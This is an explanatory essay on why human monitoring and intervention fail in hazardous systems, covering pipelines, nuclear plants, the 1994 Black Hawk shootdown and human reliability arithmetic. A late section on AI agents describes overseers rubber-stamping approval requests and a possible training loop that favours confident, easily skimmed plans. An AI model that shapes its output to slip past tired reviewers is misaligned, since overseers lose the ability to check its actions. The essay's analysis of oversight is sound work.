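# Why human oversight and monitoring fail at critical moments in safety-critical systems

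## What an overseer needs in order to act

Human oversight is the practice of assigning a person, the overseer, to watch a hazardous system and intervene when it goes wrong. Nuclear plants, refineries, pipelines and airliners depend on it, and lawmakers now want it for high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). The overseer is a human safeguard, a protective measure that works only if a person notices something and responds. Critics have long argued that human safeguards fail when they matter most. They say this can happen even when the danger is plainly visible, because nobody present has the authority to act or nobody is ready to act in time.

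*Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors*, published by US regulators in the Federal Register in 2009, describes controllers who follow routine pipeline operations on screens and watch for conditions that are becoming abnormal. A controller who sees such a condition can operate equipment remotely, or can alert someone else and leave the action to them. Suppose controllers at two pipelines see the same rise in a gas reading. One closes the valve, while the other phones a supervisor and waits. Both were attentive, but gas keeps escaping from the second pipeline while its controller waits.

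Companies put a person between the gas detector and the valve, rather than wiring the two together, partly because of false alarms. A person can work out that a detector is faulty and spare the plant a needless shutdown. Consultants make this case in Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026), and add that instruments fail too. But with this arrangement, the alarm protects nobody unless the person responds. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) gives the definition used by ISA, an automation standards body, which includes the need for a response: an alarm is a sound or a light that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response".

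### Monitoring and intervention

Monitoring means gathering and interpreting signs of how a system is behaving. Intervention means stopping, overriding or changing what the system is doing. Both must happen within the critical moment, the period between the first usable sign of danger and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, gives the most detailed recent account of what an overseer needs. It was written for AI systems, but it fits a gas alarm well enough. It lists three preconditions for monitoring. The information has to be available, which means a detector near the leak and a reading that arrives early enough to be useful. The overseer has to detect that reading on a crowded screen, and then interpret it correctly, as a leak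 and not a broken sensor. The framework treats all this as evidence that accumulates until there is enough to justify stepping in. How much is enough depends partly on how bad the overseer thinks a mistake would be, so an operator who expects trouble over a needless shutdown will probably want stronger evidence of a leak first.

In the same framework, intervention has two preconditions. The first is the overseer's capability, which includes authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the job. The second is the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on whether a valve exists, whether closing it would reduce this particular danger, how much effort and money closing it would take, and what new risks it would create. When the team tried the framework on air traffic control, they noted that oversight could fail because the division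 of responsibility between a controller and the supervisor was unclear, or because the controller had too much to do. Testing whether the controller can read a radar screen would not reveal either problem.

An overseer should count as having authority only if they have permission to intervene, know they have it, and can use it without being punished. US rules for offshore oil and gas meet much of this standard. The section *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?* covers stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job they judge unsafe. It requires companies to grant this authority to all personnel "without fear of reprisal" when danger is imminent. For pipelines, the federal code on the eCFR website requires companies to define each controller's authority to make decisions and take actions. Inspectors using a form from the South Dakota PUC, a state utilities regulator, also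 check whether controllers who share a shift have clearly separate domains.

An overseer can also have formal permission to intervene but no practical way to change the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls these cases "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. It lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. There is tentative experimental evidence that the first two are connected. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to the crash, than participants who had one. This finding is about participants' feelings and doesn't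 show whether they monitored the drone any less well.

Readiness is the other half. A ready overseer is present, alert, informed, practised and equipped well enough to intervene in the time available. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind drifts off it. Researchers have separate names for several ways this goes wrong:

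- Vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on.
- Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right.
- Automation bias is following an automated system's advice, or its silence, over other available evidence.

Since at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, people have worried that automation leaves humans with exactly the work they do badly.

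A change in how a system is used can leave nobody able to intervene, even if the software stays the same. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a human driver taking over if heavy rain blinds the sensors. If the car is then used to transport children on their own, nobody in it can take the wheel.

Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" to mean both watching and stepping in, whereas Manheim and Homewood divide supervision into control and oversight. Control is operational, happens beforehand or in real time, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. The boundary is not entirely clean, since they also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches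 in real time and may intervene. They conclude that oversight can prevent harm only if it can trigger some control. For example, an alert from an anomaly detector prevents nothing unless the person who receives it has a control to use.

They are just as firm that all oversight requires the ability to detect failures, so monitoring is still necessary. But they add that real-time human supervision can't work where harm arrives sooner than a person can understand the situation and react, however good the person is. Their example is a car's fuel injection, which no human could usefully supervise as it runs.

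### The time budget

That limit can be written as an inequality. An overseer succeeds only if

**time to detect + time to diagnose + time to get permission + time to act ≤ time available**

Engineers who design human safeguards already account for most of what an overseer needs in order to act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on fires at nuclear plants, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), defines the time available as the time from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences if nobody takes it. It counts making the decision as part of diagnosis time, and counts fetching tools, walking to the equipment and checking that the action worked as part of the time to carry it out. In the chemical industry, *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) uses the sequence "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act".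 Neither scheme has a separate term for getting permission, and both more or less presuppose that the person who decides is allowed to.

An invented case shows what the extra term can do. Gas starts to leak, the first usable reading appears at once, and the gas ignites 10 minutes later. The operator's steps take this long:

| Step | Minutes with a call for permission | Minutes without it |
|---|---|---|
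| Detect the leak | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnose it | 3 | 3 |
| Get permission | 6 | 0 |
| Close the valve | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 6 |

The call delays the valve's closing from four minutes before the fire would start to two minutes after. The operator is equally alert and skilled in both cases.

Better monitoring would help here, but it would not be enough on its own. A perfect detector that cut detection time to zero would bring the total to 10 minutes, so the valve would close just as the gas ignited. Halving both detection and diagnosis time would bring the total to 9.5 minutes. Because only the total matters, a plant that insists on the phone call could in principle make up the time in other steps, but it would have to save quite a lot.

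If anything, the sum understates the problem of needing permission, because it includes missing authority only as a delay. A supervisor may also refuse or not answer, and then the total has no upper limit. The same is true of missing readiness, since an operator who is out of the room may never detect the leak.

The call does, however, give the operator a second opinion on whether the alarm is real, and closing a valve can cause harm of its own. Whether that second opinion is worth a six-minute delay depends on how often operators are wrong and how bad a needless shutdown is. If the valve is easy to reopen, the operator could close it first and call afterwards.

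A crew with four minutes to spare may still have too little time. The NRC distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. A crew that completes an action in time on one attempt out of three has shown only that it is feasible. An action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions, so the NRC wants extra time for things a drill tends to leave out, such as locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke, or a colleague at the far end of the site. It also wants enough people on shift, with procedures, training and working communications, and it wants whoever performs the action to have no firefighting duties during the same fire.

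The time available can often be calculated in advance. Akintoye and Harrow divide the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by how fast the reading is moving. One of their cases is a gas compressor whose outlet normally runs at 62°C, with an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature climbed at, say, 4°C a minute, the operator would have 10 minutes. Setting the alarm at 70°C would add 2.5 minutes but presumably cause more false alarms.

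Akintoye and Harrow then simulated three hazards around a distillation column in a chemical plant and compared the results with an industry guideline, which recommends that a safety alarm leave the operator about 20 to 30 minutes to respond. All three hazards left far less time, and they concluded that alarms could not count as effective protection against them. The invented leak would fail the same guideline even without the phone call. Sometimes an intervention comes late because the designers gave a person a job that no person should have had, not because the person lacked permission to act.

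The obvious alternative is a safe default, a design in which the system moves to a safe state unless someone acts to keep it running. For example, a valve can shut itself when gas readings stay high. But not every system has a safe state. Gaube and colleagues point out that nobody can park or pause an aircraft in flight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises the 2025 seminar where Gaube and colleagues' framework began. A group there working on remotely supervised cars left open whether a safe state exists for the vehicle and whether anyone can enforce it unconditionally.

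### Three versions of the claim

People who say that human oversight fails may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

1. Good monitoring is not enough for safety.
2. Missing authority or readiness is a common cause of disaster.
3. Appointing an overseer without both authority and readiness adds little safety.

An overseer can see a danger and still have too little time to act on it. A single real case is enough to establish this, and the hypothetical leak shows how it can happen. How much it matters is an open question. If overseers who spot a danger nearly always manage to act on it, the claim is true but matters little, and better detectors are worth the money.

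It's easy to find people who believe some version of the claim about disasters, but testing it requires counting cases. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a conference talk, states in its abstract that a disproportionate share of process safety incidents involved required actions that went wrong or came too late. But an action might come too late because the operator was slow, the supervisor was slow or the deadline was impossible, and these problems call for different fixes. Investigators also rarely study the thousands of shifts on which an equally powerless or unprepared overseer did the same job and nothing happened, so a factor that appears in most accident reports may be just as common on shifts without accidents.

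The claim about appointing an overseer is the most ambitious, because it compares a system with a weak overseer to the same system without one. Manheim and Homewood come close to this claim when they argue that stating there is a human in the loop does not show that a system is under meaningful supervision. Their argument puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the human, but it doesn't show that the human contributes nothing. There is reason to think the human does contribute something. For example, the operator waiting on the phone can't save the pipe but can still tell people to leave the building.

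A weak overseer might also make things worse. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. If managers leave out the automatic valve because somebody is on watch, but that person has to phone for permission to act, they have replaced a safeguard that would have worked in this case with one that takes 12 minutes.

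## Theories of why oversight fails

The operator in the invented gas leak knew what to do and was waiting for permission. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) worried about operators who are free to act but no longer know how. She wrote mostly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

Oversight problems start when a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to replace them with automation. The designer can automate only the tasks he or she knows how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Most of this work is watching the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

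Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while novices overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has been watching automation may now be a novice again. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a swing in the output comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment.

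Operators' knowledge also fades. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, so any time budget that assumes they already know the plant's state is too short.

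Monitoring is also difficult because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The system therefore needs alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person can't check those decisions as they happen, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

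These problems affect operators in abnormal conditions, when they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual. Calling a supervisor may not help, because the supervisor is probably out of practice too.

The theory predicts that more reliable automation will lead to worse takeovers unless operators get practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience, so operators of the most successful automated systems, who rarely have to intervene, may need the most training. She also thought some situations called for an automatic response instead of a human takeover. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If a fault can do its damage within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

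Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, but her theory is easy to test. It would be seriously weakened if people who had only monitored for years took over as well as people with recent practice. Accident totals are a poor test, though, because they also depend on how often operators have to step in. Suppose a manual plant has 100 upsets a year and its operators mishandle 2% of them, which causes two accidents. Automation cuts the upsets to five, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 20% of them, which causes one accident. The automation has halved accidents even though operators are ten times as likely to mishandle an upset, so it could be worth having even if Bainbridge is completely right about operators.

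### Complexity and who should decide

The sociologist Charles Perrow said more about authority than Bainbridge did, in the theory of "normal accidents" that he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* classifies systems by their complexity and coupling. Parts of a complex system can interact in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can work around it. A dam, for example, is tightly coupled but not complex. A university is complex, but somebody can usually cover for an absent teacher, so it is loosely coupled.

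Perrow argued that in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, a few small failures will occasionally combine to defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. He called these accidents normal because they result from the system's structure, even though they are rare.

The staff at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any one of the accident's four failures by itself. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thought all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. This problem is harder to solve than lost skill because drills can't prepare people for a combination of failures that nobody has imagined.

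It also creates a dilemma about authority. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But if the system is also complex, people near the equipment need discretion, because only they can make sense of small, odd interactions. In the gas leak, the supervisor might know that closing the valve will starve another unit, while the operator might know that this detector misreads in wet weather. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for a system to be both centralised and decentralised. He found that risky systems tended to err towards central control, and he attributed this to the preferences of designers and managers.

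Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen coupling. They accept his point that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been added to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. A second overseer is also a form of redundancy, so under Perrow's theory adding one might carry some risk.

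Dulac and colleagues also discuss aircraft carriers, a favourite example of researchers who study "high-reliability organisations". Because there is no time to go up the chain of command, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, though not order one. This seems to partly resolve Perrow's dilemma where stopping is reliably the safer choice. But stopping something can also be the harmful act, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water.

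Perrow's theory is hard to test. Perrow himself says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* were not normal accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. This leaves many of the best-known disasters outside the theory. Safe systems are also hard to use as evidence. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control doesn't refute Perrow, because it is loosely coupled, citing design features such as the wide spacing between aircraft. Design features are the right kind of evidence, because if people inferred loose coupling from a good safety record, no safe system could count against the theory. A fair test would rate systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents. The theory would be wrong if the complex, tightly coupled systems had no more normal accidents than the rest.

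### Leveson's control loops

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a model of the process. A thermostat's model might contain only the current temperature and the target. An operator's model is a mental picture of the plant, and many accidents happen because the picture is wrong. Control can then go wrong in four ways, which the gas valve can illustrate:

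- The controller doesn't give a necessary command. The operator leaves the valve open during a leak.
- The controller gives an unsafe command. The operator opens a valve that feeds the leak.
- The command comes too early or too late. The operator closes the valve after the gas has ignited.
- The controller stops too soon or carries on too long. The operator reopens the valve before anyone has fixed the pipe.

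A correct command can also fail because the equipment, or another person, doesn't carry it out.

Leveson applies the same analysis to supervisors, managers and regulators. Each level controls the one below and needs feedback from it, so an operator's mistake may have causes several levels up. She expects problems especially where two controllers share a process or control adjoining areas. At one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it.

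### The Black Hawk shootdown

Leveson illustrates her model with an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people aboard died, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress. The weather was clear, and a radar plane with a mission crew of about 19 was supervising the no-fly zone. The crew's duties included tracking aircraft and warning fighters about friendly ones.

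The helicopter pilots had told the radar plane's crew they were going to "Lima," the code name for a town deep inside the zone. The controller who took the call didn't know what it meant and didn't look it up. He also kept the helicopters on his own radio frequency when he should have handed them to the colleague who controlled traffic in the zone. Crews usually skipped that handover because helicopters rarely went far past the border. Then mountains hid the helicopters from radar. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to draw his attention to their last position, but the director didn't respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

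The lead F-15 pilot reported an unidentified contact, and a controller replied that the spot was clear. When the pilot reported it again, another controller confirmed a radar return but didn't mention that it might be friendly. The pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, looked for three or four seconds and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The two pilots fired about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

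At least five people on the radar plane might have prevented this. Leveson's account of what each believed, drawn largely from later testimony, explains a good deal:

| Person on the radar plane | What they could have done | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for aircraft en route | Tell the fighters about the helicopters | The helicopters were still near the border |
| Controller for the no-fly zone | Warn the fighters | There were no helicopters in the zone |
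| Surveillance officer | Identify the unknown contact | Her area ended south of the zone |
| Senior director | Follow up the arrow | The helicopters had landed |
| Command officer | Order the fighters to hold fire | The pilots would ask him before shooting |

The command officer is the most interesting case because he had authority. The rules required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft they intercepted to him. A week earlier, an officer in that role had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an intercept, and they had at first ignored him. On the 14th he heard the lead pilot's calls, but he thought "engaged" meant that the pilots were going down for a look. He had a radar screen but testified that he had no idea what its symbols meant. Some pilots also believed they could fire without him if a threat was imminent. So he had formal authority, but pilots disputed it, and it was of little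 use because he didn't know where the helicopters were.

This case seems to include all four of Leveson's failures. The pilots gave an unsafe command, and the controllers never gave a necessary warning. The command officer was waiting to be asked a question before any shooting, so any order from him would have come too late. The crew removed the helicopters' symbol from the screen just after the fighters arrived, which could count as stopping tracking too soon.

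The pilots had set the seven-minute deadline themselves. The helicopters were slow, posed no serious threat to an F-15 and had covered less than 14 miles since the fighters first detected them. The mission director said the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them. A firm rule that nobody fires without the command officer's explicit approval would have given the crew time to identify the helicopters. Waiting for permission causes the fire in the gas leak, but here it would probably have saved 26 lives because doing nothing was safe.

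Leveson also traces the problem higher up the chain of command. For at least two years, daily orders told Air Force pilots to switch identification codes inside the zone, but the Army's copy omitted that instruction. Headquarters received details of the helicopter flight, but the people who scheduled the fighters did not. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, but nothing changed. The overall commander often flew on the helicopters and came away believing that the radar plane was tracking them.

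Some of this is uncertain because several witnesses faced possible courts-martial, the pilots' stories changed, and the rules of engagement stayed secret. The operation had also run for about three years without such an accident despite many of the same weaknesses, so those weaknesses didn't make disaster inevitable.

Leveson's model is even harder to refute than Perrow's. She holds that every accident involves inadequate control or a correct command that went unheeded, so no accident could contradict her. It is better to judge the model as a tool, by having engineers use it on systems that haven't failed yet and seeing whether they find hazards that other methods miss. It would also have to help them decide which hazards to fix first, since the investigators of the shootdown identified 130 factors.

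### Who takes the blame

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines who gets blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", people misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. This protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish puts it in a passage quoted in an *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*. Airline pilots are obvious candidates for such blame because, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes, they are legally responsible for the whole flight, though software controls the aircraft for most of it.

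Strictly speaking, this explains blame rather than failure. Perrow connects the two. If investigators can blame the operators, the company only has to replace them or train them better. It can leave their working conditions alone, so the next overseer has the same impossible job.

The shootdown fits Elish's account only in part. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), a statement to Congress, reports that the Air Force tried one officer, who was acquitted, and gave ten others reprimands or milder letters. The officer on trial, the senior director on the radar plane, had missed the arrow but hadn't written the conflicting orders or fired a missile, so he fits the idea of a crumple zone fairly well. The pilots don't, because they had complete control over whether to shoot. The blame also didn't stop the military from fixing problems. It gave the helicopters new radios, painted white recognition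 strips on their rotor blades, retrained all the radar-plane crews and required them to track helicopters.

To test Elish's idea properly, researchers would have to judge how much control each person had without knowing who was blamed. If blame followed control fairly closely, the theory would have little to explain.

### AI agents and the people who approve their actions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little human direction. Many agents stop and ask the user to approve their next action. The user has the authority to refuse but, according to Mitchell and colleagues, lacks the capacity to judge. They sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The agent produces more than anyone can read and keeps asking for approval,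 so the user stops paying close attention. The user also does less of the underlying work and gets worse at it.

Mitchell and colleagues add a step to Bainbridge's account. Developers may use people's approvals as a training signal. If a tired user approves a plan without reading it, that approval counts as a success, and training then favours confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which users scrutinise even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and don't show it happening in any real system.

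Mitchell and colleagues' position paper offers stronger evidence that people oversee AI agents badly than that overseeing agents makes them worse at it. All of its evidence comes from other people's work. Some is directly relevant, such as a study in which experienced developers took shortcuts: they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But that study doesn't show that people get worse over time. For the decline, the paper relies on studies of people who use AI for long periods, users' own reports and early brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. The essay writers weren't overseeing an agent. Users and overseers are now often the same people, as Mitchell and colleagues could reply, but it is still an inference that what happens to people when they use AI also happens when they oversee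 it.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This seems right about the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Neither side has the long-term data to settle the question.

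Their proposal to plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether the user catches them could help test the central claim. A company could do this for a year with people who oversee agents and with similar people who still do the work by hand. If the overseers' catch rate didn't fall relative to the other group's, that claim would be in doubt. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it, so she would have had doubts about this method. However, a little less trust in AI agents may be good.

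Mitchell and colleagues also seem to disagree with Bainbridge about interruptions. Bainbridge thought frequent alarms kept operators in practice, while Mitchell and colleagues think frequent approval requests wear people out. Both could be right, because an operator who answers an alarm has to work out what is wrong and control the plant, whereas a user can answer an approval request with a click. If that's the explanation, agents that regularly hand back part of the task should keep their overseers in better practice than agents that only ask for permission.

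## Calculating how far a human safeguard can be relied on

Bainbridge, Perrow and Leveson explain why an overseer might fail, but an engineer deciding whether to install an automatic valve also needs to know how often. Human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering, tries to estimate this. It usually produces a human error probability, the chance that a person or crew fails to perform a particular task when it is needed.

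### Time and the chance of a diagnosis

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The final edition, from 1983, includes a curve for control-room crews facing an abnormal event:

| Minutes since the alarm | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
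|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

These figures rest largely on expert judgement, and the handbook puts wide bounds on them. At ten minutes, for example, the range runs from 0.01 to 1.

The curve covers only diagnosis, so an analyst first subtracts the time the crew needs for everything else. Suppose a crew has 30 minutes and the action itself takes 10. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, which gives a failure probability of 0.01. If the crew must also spend 10 minutes phoning a supervisor for permission, only 10 minutes remain and the probability rises tenfold to 0.1, even if the supervisor always agrees.

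Nuclear regulators also use a blunter rule, that a safety analysis should not count on operators acting in the first minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets this period at about 30 minutes. Engineered systems should keep the plant within its safe limits for that long without anyone having to start, adjust or disable them. Operators may still act sooner, but the designer shouldn't depend on it. The THERP curve also reaches 0.001 at 30 minutes.

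American plants were already running when regulators took up the question. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, some designs in 1978 relied on operators to respond to certain upsets. In some reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system between modes by hand after a pipe break, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests for such actions. If an action fails them, the designer has to automate it or redesign the system.

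Small changes to a plant can unintentionally reduce the time operators have to respond. In 1997 the NRC reviewed a modified cooling switchover that assumed operators had 11.3 minutes after a small break. The modification had shortened the time they had to respond, and the NRC ruled that it raised an unreviewed safety question.

### Multipliers for bad conditions

A time curve doesn't account for some diagnoses being harder than others. SPAR-H is a simpler method that Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory describe as widely used by industry and regulators. It starts from a base probability of error, which is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight factors, such as stress, training and the quality of procedures, and multiplies the base probability by a number assigned to each rating.

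Take an operator who has barely enough time (a multiplier of 10) and is under extreme stress (a multiplier of 5):

**0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5**

The operator is now as likely to fail as to succeed. If the situation is also highly complex, with another multiplier of 5, the product is 2.5, which can't be a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more bad factors:

**2.5 ÷ (0.01 × 249 + 1) ≈ 0.72**

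The ratings are harder to defend than the arithmetic. The multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time matches a cautious THERP table for first-pass screening, which gives a failure probability of 0.1 at 20 minutes and 0.5 at 10 minutes. An analyst who thinks "barely adequate" means 10 minutes could argue for a multiplier of 50, which would raise the operator's failure probability to 0.5 before any allowance for stress.

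### What an alarm is worth

Engineers in the process industries generally count risk reduction in factors of ten, as Fialkowski and colleagues explain. Under the international standard IEC 61511, a company can claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system, which usually includes the alarm and the operator's response to it. The company must therefore assume that this layer of protection fails at least one time in ten.

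Even that may be too optimistic, because the equipment can fail as well as the operator. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that the hardware would fail with a probability of 0.045 in an ordinary control system and 0.024 in a safety-rated one. To keep the overall failure rate within one in ten, the operator could fail no more than about 6% of the time with ordinary hardware, or 8% with safety-rated hardware. Neither system could reduce risk a hundredfold, even if the operator never failed.

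Combining the ordinary hardware with the THERP curve gives a rough estimate of how the operator's available time affects the alarm's reliability. With ten minutes for diagnosis, the alarm fails about 14% of the time, which is too often to justify its tenfold credit, but with 20 minutes the failure rate drops to about 5.5%, which is low enough. The curve describes nuclear control rooms, so the figures for a chemical plant could be quite different.

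These calculations leave out false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 1% of safe checks. If a hazard is present in one of 10,000 checks, the detector will produce on average 0.99 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, because about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false even if it never missed a hazard. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of safe checks would help much more, since about one alarm in 11 would then be real. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would make about half the alarms real, though the pair would miss 2% of hazards instead of 1%. But if wet weather triggers false alarms in both detectors at once, much of the benefit disappears.

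It can still make sense to act on every alarm. If a needless shutdown costs $10,000 and a fire costs $50 million, closing the valve is clearly worthwhile even when the chance of a fire is only 1%. At that chance, it is worthwhile whenever a fire would cost more than about 100 times as much as a shutdown. But an operator who follows this policy will shut the plant down needlessly about 100 times for each fire prevented. If managers treat each of those shutdowns as a mistake, the operator will probably start phoning for permission first, and the calculation for the detector doesn't account for that.

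### Why a second overseer adds less than expected

A second overseer can catch hazards that the first misses. If each misses 10% of hazards and they fail independently, both will miss only 1%. But two people in the same room may not fail independently. They may trust the same faulty gauge, or one may take the other's silence as a sign that all is well. In the Black Hawk shootdown, three people on the radar plane had each concluded, for somewhat different reasons, that the helicopters weren't in the danger area.

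THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. Each has a formula for the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed, where *p* is the second person's ordinary chance of failing:

| Dependence | Formula | Second misses after first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
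| High | (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

With high dependence, the second overseer catches fewer than half of what the first one misses. Better training for the second person would help little, because even if *p* fell to zero, the formula would still give a 50% chance of a second miss. Giving that person a different instrument or a different supervisor would be more useful.

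The formulas assume that the first overseer stays as careful after others are added. That may not hold for guards at nuclear sites. The United States quickly deployed more of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. A new guard might be working for thieves and help them past the other guards, which is a common-mode error. Each guard might relax because others are on watch. Sagan calls this social shirking, and it resembles the effect psychologists look for in bystander experiments. An organisation that feels safer might also take more risks, which is called overcompensation.

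Adding a second overseer is worthless if it leads both people to shirk enough. If one person working alone misses 10%, two independent overseers do no better than that person once each misses about 32%. This threshold falls to 27% with moderate dependence between the two and to 17% with high dependence. A fairly modest loss of care would therefore cancel the benefit of the second person when the two share a screen and a boss.

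*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanism is possible, but not whether real guards slacken that much. Sagan's argument mostly shows that multiplying 10% by 10% isn't enough to work out how reliable two guards are. It doesn't show that adding guards is usually a bad idea.

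### Testing the predictions on real crews

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, was an unusually direct test of these methods. Fourteen licensed crews faced accidents in a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at each task. The analysts didn't know how the crews had done, and the staff who scored the crews didn't know the predictions.

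One accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, the part of the plant where reactor water heats the water that becomes steam. In the standard version, 13 of the 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator in time. When the experimenters added a broken steam line and took away the radiation readings, only seven did.

In the hardest task, crews had five minutes to detect a leaking relief valve, and all seven crews that faced it failed. One analysis had put the chance of failure at 0.025. If that had been right, and the crews were independent, the probability of all seven failing would have been about six in a trillion. The analysts had assumed that a crew following the right procedure had already made its diagnosis, but the procedure led the crews on to other steps, and clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the five minutes were up.

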